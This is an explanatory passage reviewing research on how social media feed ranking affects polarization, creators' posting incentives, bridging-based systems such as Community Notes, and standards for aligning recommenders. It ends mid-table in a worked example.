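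Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful or had a meaningful connection on each platform, and whether they had seen anything that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The decline came mainly from adding news and adding posts that challenged stereotypes, both of which brought unfamiliar sources into people's feeds. Adding news produced the largest falls in both polarization and good experiences. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization nearly as much with no clear loss of enjoyment, so a platform may be able to reduce polarization without making its feed less enjoyable.

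### Why removing ranking and changing it can have different effects

People's attitudes stay the same when researchers remove a ranking algorithm but change when they adjust one. This may seem odd because, if ranking makes people hostile, removing it should help at least as much as improving it.

But removing ranking changes many things at once, and some of the effects can cancel out. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed on Facebook had less uncivil content but more political content. Imagine a user who sees 100 posts a day. In the ranked feed, 3 are hostile political posts and 11 are other political posts. In the chronological feed, the numbers are 2 and 15. If each hostile post adds 2 units to the user's dislike of the other party and each of the others adds 0.5, both feeds add 11.5 units. Now keep the ranked feed but replace two of its hostile posts with holiday photos.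 The total falls to 7.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

In this example, a researcher who compared the ranked and chronological feeds would find no difference, and could wrongly conclude that the order of posts doesn't matter. The chronological feed also affects what people see. It favours those who post most often, and they aren't necessarily kinder about their opponents.

The Meta experiments also changed people's exposure to hostility very little. Nyhan and colleagues moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed, including family news. This reduced the posts participants saw from about 267 a day to 255, and the uncivil ones from roughly eight to seven. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, and did so on X, where far more of the content is political. About half the posts in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared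 with 14% of what the control group saw on Facebook in 2020.

If this explanation is right, an experiment that targeted hostile posts on Facebook should find a larger effect than the Meta experiments did. Stray and colleagues came close to testing this, since their extension changed Facebook as well as X and Reddit. But each participant got the same kind of ranking on all three platforms, so the researchers cannot say how much of the change in attitudes came from Facebook. The result for people who had not been using X suggests that Facebook may not have contributed much.

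### How large the effects are

| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Affective polarization | Other political effects | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order, Facebook and Instagram | Users of both platforms | 3 months | No clear change | None clear | Much less time |
| No reshared posts, Facebook | Facebook users | 3 months | No clear change | News knowledge down 0.07 SD | – |
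| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No clear change | None clear | No clear change in time |
| Ranking switched on, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No clear change | Policy views 0.12 SD to the right | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
| Ranking switched off, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No clear change | None clear | No clear change in engagement |
| Hostile posts moved down or up, X | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 degrees, down or up | – | Less time with fewer hostile posts |
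| Five new rankings, three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | Down 0.027 SD (about 1.5 degrees) | Social trust up 0.06 SD | More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit |

(SD stands for standard deviations. The participants in each row include the people whose feeds the researchers left alone.)

The results for affective polarization conflict less than they seem to, even though one study found an effect and two did not. Stray and colleagues estimated that the five new rankings reduced polarization by 0.027, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.05. Guess and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 or larger, so they might well have missed a reduction of 0.027 from a chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues could detect effects as small as about 0.02 within their own sample, so their null result is harder to explain in this way.

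The table understates how much larger Piccardi and colleagues' effect is than that of the five new rankings in the last row. Their 2 degrees are a change in feelings towards the other party alone, whereas the 1.5 degrees for the new rankings are a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. About half of that change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, so the comparable figure for the new rankings is probably below one degree.

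Stray and colleagues describe their result as a reversal of about two and a half years of rising polarization. The arithmetic is correct (1.5 degrees divided by 0.6 degrees per year), but given the margin of error on the 1.5 degrees, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to five years. The researchers think that users had probably finished adjusting by the end of the experiment. If so, the new rankings would lower polarization once rather than every year, and it would return to its earlier level in two or three years if whatever else is driving it continued.

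The project's newsletter is more optimistic. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* contrasts the result with one-off treatments, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees but wear off. A change to an algorithm would keep working as long as the platform kept it. The newsletter also argues that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted the new rankings, partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones. This is plausible, as participants used the three sites on their computers for only about nine minutes a day.

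Cunningham makes a similar point about the Meta experiments. He says they reduced one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, which is little compared with years of use by almost everyone. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. The Meta researchers could easily have missed an effect of one degree, which would then correspond to a total of 10 to 20 degrees. The gap between the parties has grown by about 25 degrees since 1978, so the null results are compatible with social media having caused most of that growth.

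Yet Cunningham doubts that it did, partly because of the historical and international trends that other sceptics cite. He also estimates that social media accounts for only about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, while cable television and talk radio supply much of the most partisan material. He acknowledges that his multiplier of 10 or 20 is a rough guess, and if the true effect in the experiments was zero, the multiplied effect is also zero.

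The shift in policy views on X is larger than any effect that Stray and colleagues found. An extra 5 to 7 people in every hundred gave the more conservative answer to the questions about Trump and Ukraine's president, and a shift of that size could matter in a close election. But this finding comes from one experiment with 1,206 people on one platform in one summer, and X has since rebuilt its recommender. Participants did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, concludes that the algorithm changed people's positions on particular issues but did not lead them to switch parties.

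All these researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept posting as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people would see posts from friends whose feeds had also changed, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

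## How ranking changes what creators post

Suppose Cal has 10,000 followers and posts jibes at people who vote for the other party. Five of his followers join an experiment that moves hostile posts down their feeds. Cal loses a few replies, doesn't notice, and keeps posting jibes. If the platform moved hostile posts down for everybody, he would lose much of his audience and might try posting about something else, such as home repairs.

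Experiments on individual feeds can measure only the first situation. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, two of the new rankings moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list being sorted, which is a big change for the reader. But the participants were spread over three platforms, so hardly any creator could have noticed it.

### Interference between participants

A randomized experiment normally assumes that each person's result depends only on their own treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments on social media have this problem, because what one user does changes what other users see.

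Let Y(own, others) be the number of hostile posts a person sees in a day, given the ranking of their own feed and of everyone else's. Then:

**what the experiment measures = Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)**

**effect of changing the whole platform = Y(new, new) − Y(old, old)**

Suppose a user sees ten hostile posts a day, and a new ranking hides half of them. The experiment records a fall of five. If the platform adopted the new ranking and creators responded by writing 40% fewer hostile posts, the user would see three, a fall of seven. If creators instead wrote 60% more to win back lost readers, the user would see eight, a fall of two. The experiment could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of adopting the ranking.

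Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment across the United States in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and showed them how many others had. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends, so the total effect was more than five times the direct effect. That ratio doesn't carry over to ranking, because it comes from friends copying one another and not from creators changing what they post. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that individual experiments are likely to underestimate the effects of social media, but they accept that feedback can also weaken or reverse an effect.

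### Ranking as a selection environment

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026), a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Ranking, which Clementson calls a "selection environment" for messages, also rewards some messages over others, and people who post learn which ones spread. Over time, this changes the supply of posts available to everyone.

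To illustrate the comparison with natural selection, suppose 10% of posts are jibes, each jibe reaches twice as many people as any other post, and next month's posts copy this month's in proportion to their reach. Jibes will make up 18% of posts after one month, 31% after two and 64% after four. This can happen without any creator changing style, if those who write jibes post more and the others stop posting. It can also happen without changing any reader's opinion, which is why Clementson thinks weak or mixed results on persuasion, such as the null results of 2020, are compatible with serious harm to the supply of information.

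The numbers depend entirely on the assumption that creators copy whichever posts spread widely. Clementson's argument therefore needs evidence that ranking rewards particular kinds of post, and separate evidence that creators respond to those rewards.

### Which accounts Twitter's ranking rewarded

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reused the feeds from Milli and colleagues' 2023 Twitter audit but analyzed accounts instead of individual tweets. To balance the sample politically, it matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

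In the chronological feeds, six of the ten accounts that reached the most participants were news organizations, including the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten in the ranked feeds, where political commentators and meme accounts replaced them. Elon Musk, the new owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

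Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones, whichever party the reader supported. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how accounts posted, whether they were verified and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, while those that posted more about politics in general lost it. The researchers conclude that Twitter was probably rewarding accounts for their style of posting and for Musk's attention, rather than for conservative politics itself.

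These are correlations from a little over two weeks, and they show only that there was something to gain from agitating people. Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that a small group of extreme voices dominates discussion on social media. If that is right, the incentive could change what everyone reads by changing the behaviour of only a few people.

### Facebook's 2018 change

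The best-known case of creators responding to a ranking change began in January 2018, when Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that got people talking to one another. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 showed that a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30. A holiday photo that Facebook expected to get 100 likes would therefore score 100, while a provocative post that it expected to get ten likes and ten substantial comments would score 310.

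According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. Jonah Peretti, then head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that one of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn about 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. The company's posts about self-care and animals were doing poorly.

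In an internal Facebook report from April 2019 on political parties in Europe, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. A Facebook spokesman told the *Journal* that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, which is true but doesn't explain why a party would change its posts in 2018.

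The Polish figure is only one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become nasty has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook. The documents are more convincing as a whole, because publishers and parties with little in common described the same pressure and complained about it to Facebook, which could remove it.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) offers a broader measure. It covers 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 by a tenth of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. About 18% of the posts were political. That share rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because the pages and groups published fewer non-political posts. For example, if a set of pages publishes 18 political posts and 82 others, and then cuts the others to 60, the political share rises from 18% to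 23% without any increase in political posts.

Zaman and colleagues describe this as a loss of visibility for non-political posts. But their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed, so the finding may mean that pages about cooking or football posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The study also compares activity before and after the ranking change, in a year with American midterm elections, and no part of Facebook was without the new ranking to serve as a comparison.

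In theory, giving more weight to likes or reshares in a ranking could spread falsehoods even if creators ignored the change. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a feedback loop between what users do and what the ranking shows, and finds that the added weight amplifies misinformation.

### How likes teach outrage

Ordinary users can learn what to post from the likes they get. In 2021, William Brady and colleagues at Yale published a study that used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage afterwards. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, participants learned to choose outraged posts when these brought more approval.

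On Twitter, doubling the response to a user's outrage predicted only roughly 2 to 3% more outrage from that user the next day. That would hardly change how a person with 50 followers posts, but the effect could be larger for a politician, whose most successful tweet may get a hundred times the usual response. People in politically extreme networks reacted less to likes, apparently because everyone else's tweets already showed them that outrage was normal.

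Brady's team studied likes and shares, which would exist in a chronological feed too. Ranking affects their number by changing how many people see a tweet. If a ranked feed shows an angry tweet to twice as many people as a calm one, the angry tweet's author gets twice as many likes even if readers find both equally good. The study supports the claim that creators learn from their audience, but it doesn't show how much less outrage they would learn to express without ranking.

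### Cases where creators did not respond

If politicians adapt quickly, Twitter's switch to a ranked feed on 10 February 2016 should have visibly changed what they posted. *Blameocracy* (2025) measures how often politicians' tweets blamed somebody for a bad outcome or claimed credit for a good one, and finds no jump in a 90-day window around the switch. It concludes that ranking did not contribute meaningfully to the later rise in such tweets.

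That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A test for a sudden jump will miss politicians who take a year to learn what spreads, and Clementson's argument predicts such slow learning. The result still counts against any claim that ranking changes political language suddenly.

News outlets on Facebook also seem to have kept posting when ranking made their posts less visible. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news posts fell significantly more than reactions to other accounts' posts, but the supply of news apparently held up. Posting a link to an existing article takes almost no effort, so an outlet has little reason to stop. By contrast, a party that wants more comments has to write something different, and the 2018 documents suggest that parties did.

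### A model of clickbait and quality

When creators respond to ranking, they could make better posts, since people engage with those too. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to work out when competition for engagement leaves users better off.

The players are two or more creators, who each make one post. They choose how much quality to put into it and how many "gaming tricks", such as a sensational headline or an insult. Both increase engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In one version of the model:

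**user's gain = quality − tricks/t + α**

**engagement = quality + tricks**

**creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks**

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value to the user of a post made with no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform shows the user the most engaging post that would not leave them worse off than reading nothing. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their post, and pays the cost of making it either way.

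Suppose there are two creators, adding tricks takes no effort, and α and t both equal 1. If the platform picks a post at random, each creator has a 50% chance of being picked whatever they do, so neither makes any effort and the user gains 1. If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds tricks until the user is barely willing to read the post. A creator can then get ahead only by improving quality, because the user will tolerate more tricks in a better post.

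No single level of quality is stable. If one creator always chose 0.5, the other could win every time with 0.51. In equilibrium, where neither creator can do better by changing strategy alone, each chooses a quality at random between 0 and 1. The better of the two posts has an average quality of two-thirds.

| How the platform chooses | Quality of the post shown | Tricks in it | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
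| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement leads creators to make much better posts than random selection does, but the tricks they use to attract engagement cancel out the benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for these tricks and would enjoy a post even without any effort from its creator (α above zero), engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random selection. If α is zero or less, users gain nothing under either rule. Engagement ranking therefore does the most harm where people would have enjoyed the posts anyway, as with friends' holiday photos.

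The result is less clear when users differ in how much they tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user in which engagement ranking does better than random choice, and others in which it does worse. It tends to do better when the two kinds are fairly similar. If tolerances vary widely, each creator aims at a narrow group and invests little in quality, and total engagement can end up lower than if the platform had ranked by quality. A company that cares only about engagement might therefore do better by ranking for quality, provided it can measure it.

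Making tricks harder lowers quality in this model, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms should publish their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, so that creators waste less effort on guessing. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes YouTube creators as trying "blindly" to appease the algorithm, so they probably do waste effort this way. In the table, however, making tricks effortless raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lowers the user's gain from 0.08 to zero, so publishing the formula might improve posts while leaving users slightly worse off.

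The model also assumes that users can tell how good a post is before they read it, but clickbait works because they can't. If the model let creators deceive users, the user's gain could fall below zero, so the model may overstate how well engagement ranking serves users.

Immorlica and colleagues used the tweets from the Twitter audit to test one prediction, that posts with more tricks should also have higher quality. They treated an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality, and found weak positive correlations (0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). This is weak support for the prediction because likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes and quality had no effect.

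Creators can also drift apart without using any tricks. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a platform where creators move towards the opinions of the people who see their posts. For example, suppose users are spread evenly from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, with one creator at −0.1 and another at +0.1. If the recommender sends each user to the closer creator, the left-hand creator's audience averages −0.5 and the right-hand creator's averages +0.5, so both have a reason to move outwards. The paper shows that creators form clusters in this way when the recommender simply maximizes satisfaction, defined as closeness between a user's opinion and the post. Taking account of the opinions of a user's friends, and of friends of friends, reduces the clustering but makes the recommendations less satisfying.

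### Simulated platforms without engagement ranking

Some researchers doubt that ranking is the root of the problem. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users on respondents to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

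About 92% of follows went to users of the same party. A tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or any optimization for engagement, because people repost what provokes them and those reposts determine who gains followers.

However, the basic version of the platform used engagement to choose some posts. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed, and the other half from widely reposted posts by strangers. The fairer test is a version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order.

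| | Basic version | Chronological version |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Removing engagement from the feed greatly reduced the inequality, though much remained. It did not reduce the sorting by party, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the feed isn't boosting other posts. They also tried a version that favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning. This weakened the link and cut same-side follows to about 87%, but concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

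The simulation didn't measure hostility, so it doesn't show whether people would be as unpleasant to one another without ranking. Its users also had no income or votes to gain from a larger audience, which is the main reason to expect real creators to adapt. And language models learn to imitate people partly from text written on ranked platforms, so simulated partisans may reproduce habits that real partisans developed in response to ranking.

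Larooij and Törnberg offer their results as a starting point and admit that such simulations are hard to check against reality. Evidence from real platforms gives the results some support. Even where no algorithm ranks posts, a user's lower-quality news posts get more engagement on average than their better ones. Readers would reward some bad posts under any system, but how much ranking adds is still unknown.

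### Testing a whole region

Ranking experiments on individual users have a control group, but creators don't change what they post in response. Creators do respond to platform-wide changes like Facebook's in 2018, but then there is no control group. An experiment on whole regions could prompt creators to respond and still have a control group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying larger units for this reason, including connected groups of users instead of scattered ones.

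A platform could divide a country into 60 regions and give a new ranking to, say, 10% of people in some regions and 90% in others. The most informative comparison would be between people in different regions who kept the old ranking. If those in the 90% regions saw fewer hostile posts than those in the 10% regions, the difference would have to come from other people's behaviour, because their own ranking hadn't changed. Researchers could then check whether the same creators were posting differently or new ones had replaced them.

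This would work well for a local newspaper with nearly all its readers in one region, but badly for a national politician, whose followers would be spread across all 60 regions and who would therefore get no clear signal. The experiment would also have to run for a year or more to give creators time to learn. Because the sample size would be 60 regions, however many people lived in them, the experiment could miss a modest effect.

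A nationwide change would also affect national politicians. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government has moved towards making chronological feeds the default, and thinks other countries may treat this as a trial. Researchers could compare creators whose audiences are mostly Australian with similar creators in New Zealand, starting well before the switch. The comparison would be rough, since users could presumably turn ranking back on and the two countries have different elections and scandals. But it could test the prediction from Larooij and Törnberg's simulation that a chronological feed would spread attention more evenly while giving the most partisan accounts a larger advantage.

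## What it would mean for a whole platform to be aligned

A trial across whole regions could show that a new ranking makes creators post differently, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement. Researchers have proposed several standards for this, which differ in whose interests count, what evidence counts and who has the final say.

| Standard | Aligned with whom | Measured how | Decided by whom |
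|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective preference | Each user | What users say when they look back | The user, as interpreted by the company |
| Values engineering | People whose problems the designers notice | Labels that people give to sample content | Company staff |
| Retention or satisfaction | Users who stay | Return visits and surveys | The company |
| Bridging | People on both sides of a divide | Approval from people who usually disagree | Raters, under the company's formula |
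| Public-interest norm | Readers as citizens | The mix of content in the feed | A publisher or public body |

### What users would want on reflection

In their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon say that a better-aligned recommender would do more to serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the user would want with more information and more time to think. It would also need less supervision from the user and be less likely to cause serious harm, for example by showing someone traumatic material.

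One of their suggestions is a monthly summary of how each user spent their time. Suppose it tells a woman that 40% of her viewing was politics and 5% was instructional videos. She sets her ideal at 15% politics and 30% instructional videos, and the recommender steers her feed towards that mix. The company then doesn't have to guess from her clicks what she considers a good feed.

Most people would probably ignore the summary, though, as they ignore the controls that platforms already offer. The company would have to infer their reflective preferences from their behaviour or from the few people who answered, and could again misread what they want.

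Reflection also doesn't make people fair-minded. In the Twitter audit, attacks on the other side were about as common as before when tweets were ranked by what users said they wanted, so such a feed may cater to its user's biases. Defenders of the reflective standard can reply that a better-informed user would have chosen differently, but nobody can observe that choice.

Vendrov and Nixon also warn that a partly aligned recommender could be worse than current ones in ways that are harder to detect. If it filtered out whatever made people angry, it would suppress reports of genocide along with pointless quarrels. The same technique would also let the company make users angrier.

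### Values engineering

Companies mostly fix one problem at a time. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call this "values engineering" and divide it into three steps. Staff first notice a problem and name it, such as clickbait. They then have people label examples and train software to recognize more of them. Finally, they use the software's labels to change the recommender, either by adding the labels to its training objective, favouring new versions that reduce the problem, or moving individual posts down as the feed is built.

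This has worked well for clickbait. Early fixes used simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on human-labelled examples, and these classifiers worked better.

It works less well for broader goals. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" tried to improve well-being, using interactions as the proxy. The company could count more comments as progress while publishers complained that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing on whether well-being had improved.

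They object that values engineering is reactive and favours the problems that designers and their friends notice. It also favours the designers' own moral views, because designers decide what counts as a problem. Fixing one problem can cause another, as when a platform that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for watch time gets less clickbait but more compulsive viewing.

Stray and colleagues tried to broaden the list of concerns in their 2024 synthesis, where they ask "valuable to whom?" They combined earlier lists of values with the results of a workshop for about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their background beforehand, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all were based in the United States, so the researchers added ideas from elsewhere, including African philosophical traditions that emphasize bonds between people.

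The result is a list of about thirty values, from privacy and entertainment to tradition and environmental sustainability. Designers can use it to notice values they have missed, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between them. For example, a platform that infers from someone's behaviour that they are ill could offer useful information early, but many people would consider the inference an invasion of privacy. The synthesis leaves open how stakeholders should settle such conflicts.

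### Retention and satisfaction

A company could avoid choosing among thirty values by asking only whether users come back or say they are satisfied. Measuring long-term retention corrects some mistakes that short experiments miss, but it also rewards habits that don't benefit people and leaves out everyone who never joined or has already left.

Surveys measure satisfaction more directly, but few people answer them, and the results can be manipulated. If 20 viewers rate a post and half approve, the approval rate is 50%. If ten fans could add favorable answers, it would rise to 67%. Choosing respondents at random makes this much harder, since the fans would have to be a large part of the audience. But creators could still ask all their followers to answer "yes" whenever a survey appears, and staff whose work is judged by the score could choose a question that is more likely to get a favorable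 answer.

### How bridging works

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. According to Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, it is meant to promote mutual understanding and trust across divides. They stress that this does not mean "making everyone believe the same things", and that people can keep disagreeing as long as they do so constructively.

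The largest working example is Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if its ratings pass a test designed to detect agreement across viewpoints. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the test, which predicts each rating with a formula:

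**predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)**

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how lenient this rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. i(note) is the remaining helpfulness, which viewpoint and leniency can't explain. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, using a method called matrix factorization, so nobody has to label raters as left-wing or right-wing. In the original version, a note needed an i(note) of at least 0.40 to be published.

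Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, left-wing raters are at +1 and right-wing raters are at −1. Ninety left-wing and ten right-wing raters judge two notes. All of the left-wing raters and none of the right-wing raters find the first note helpful. In each group, 75% find the second note helpful.

| | Overall approval | i(note) | f(note) | Published by a vote needing 84% | Published by bridging |
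|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Second note | 75% | 0.55 | 0 | No | Yes |

For the first note, the formula has to give 1 for the left (0.2 + 0.30 + 0.50) and 0 for the right (0.2 + 0.30 − 0.50), so the left's greater numbers don't help the note. Birdwatch first used a vote with an 84% threshold, which would have published the first note and rejected the second.

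If only the left had rated the first note, the ratings would fix the sum of i(note) and f(note) at 0.8 but not how to divide it. To keep a few ratings from having too much effect, the software adds a penalty for large values, and it penalizes i(note) five times as heavily as f(note). The division with the smallest total penalty is 0.13 for i(note) and 0.67 for f(note). The software therefore attributes most of the one-sided support to the raters' viewpoint until people on the other side also rate the note helpful.

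Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, and people who saw notes chosen by the vote were 22% less likely. The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among algorithms. In a later survey the figure was 26%, though that survey used notes that had scored too low for publication.

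### Where bridging falls short

X's test is strict and slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Most misleading posts have reached most of their audience by then. Meta, which adopted a version of the system in 2025, publishes 6% of its notes.

Part of the delay comes from the penalty on i(note), which Laprevotte calculates has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings point to an eventual score of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an eventual score of 0.5 needs 36. Many notes never get that many ratings. The penalty protects against a handful of coordinated raters, but Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

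The method's results also depend on which disagreements it can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that raters disagree along at least two lines. One is left against right, and the other seems to be trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. X's software represents only one line. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

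Two left-wing raters who disagree about whether to trust health agencies might both approve of a note on vaccines, but X's model would not count this as agreement across a divide. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Their model with two lines also gave these notes low helpfulness scores, so adding a second line would not be enough to publish them. X would also have to decide which divides a note must bridge.

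A small group that cuts across the main divide may get nothing from bridging. Suppose a platform chooses five posts for 100 people, half left-wing and half right-wing, and 10 people on each side want posts in a minority language. A post in that language has support from both sides, but only 20% on each. The platform will fill all five places with posts that the other 80 people like.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) studies rules that protect such groups. One rule, "justified representation", can be applied to choosing five posts. If a fifth of the users all approve of the same post, at least one of them must approve of one of the five chosen. In tests on data from an online deliberation platform, no selection method was best on every democratic criterion.

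Bridging may also favour bland posts, since opponents agree more easily on how to fix a tap than on how to fund a hospital. And it can't surface what nobody has posted. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, makes this point about biases of omission.

Bridging is also hard to apply to feeds because few users rate posts for helpfulness. In the field experiment by Stray and colleagues, the bridging algorithm instead used a language model's estimates, which the researchers did not systematically check. Its disappointing result may therefore be due more to the estimates than to bridging itself.

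### Norms set by a publisher or public body

Newspapers have never left the front page entirely to readers' preferences. An editor may think that people should see some political news even if they prefer crime stories, and a public broadcaster may have a duty to inform. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a way to add such a norm to an existing recommender. Their method, NAILS, takes a target mix of categories and adjusts the probability that each reader will choose each article:

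**new score = old probability × (target share of category ÷ current share of category)**

Suppose a recommender's output is 40% sport, 20% politics and 40% entertainment, and the editor wants 30%, 30% and 40%. The method multiplies sport by 0.75 and politics by 1.5. A reader with a 6% chance of choosing a football report and a 4% chance of choosing a budget story now gets the budget story first (6.0 against 4.5). A keen football fan, with chances of 10% and 4%, still gets football first (7.5 against 6.0). Recommendations therefore still depend on each reader's interests, while the overall mix moves towards the editor's target. The publisher can also apply only part of the change.

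Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. With a target based on the newspaper's editorial choices, the adjusted recommender predicted readers' clicks slightly better than the original. With a target that gave every category an equal share, it predicted them worse. Whether following a norm reduces engagement therefore depends on the norm.

The test had no live readers, so it can't show whether people would have put up with the new mix or learned anything from it. The researchers also inferred the mix editors wanted from the articles editors had made available, rather than asking them. The target therefore rests on editors' revealed preferences, which carry the same risk of being misread.

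A category is also a crude measure of public interest. A misleading article about the budget and an excellent one both count as politics. Social media companies have no editor users have chosen to trust. If a government set the target instead, it could use the target to promote stories that served its own interests.

### Four posts under four standards

The user who follows Ana, Ben and Cal also follows Dee, a local reporter who has posted an article about a plan to close the town hospital's emergency department. All the predictions in this example are invented.

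The example's engagement score uses X's weights from August 2026, including the bonus for replies between people who follow each other. The user has a 3% chance of liking Dee's article, a 0.6% chance of replying, a 0.4% chance of copying the link and a 0.2% chance of marking it "not interested". The stated-preference score is a predicted survey answer for each post, between −1 ("don't show me posts like this") and +1 ("show me more"). The bridging score is the post's equivalent of i(note), with μ set to 0.2. The two political sides' approval rates are 50% and 50% for Ana's post, 75% and 71% for Ben's, 85% and 5% for Cal's, and 70% and 40% for Dee's.

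The public-interest norm works like NAILS but multiplies the engagement score. Its target raises local news from 5% of the feed to 30%, so the norm multiplies Dee's score by six. The target also raises practical advice from 15% to 20%, and cuts personal posts from 50% to 40% and political banter from 30% to 10%.

| Post | Engagement | Stated preference | Bridging | Public-interest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
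| Ana's wedding photo | 0.33 | **0.6** | 0.30 | 0.26 |
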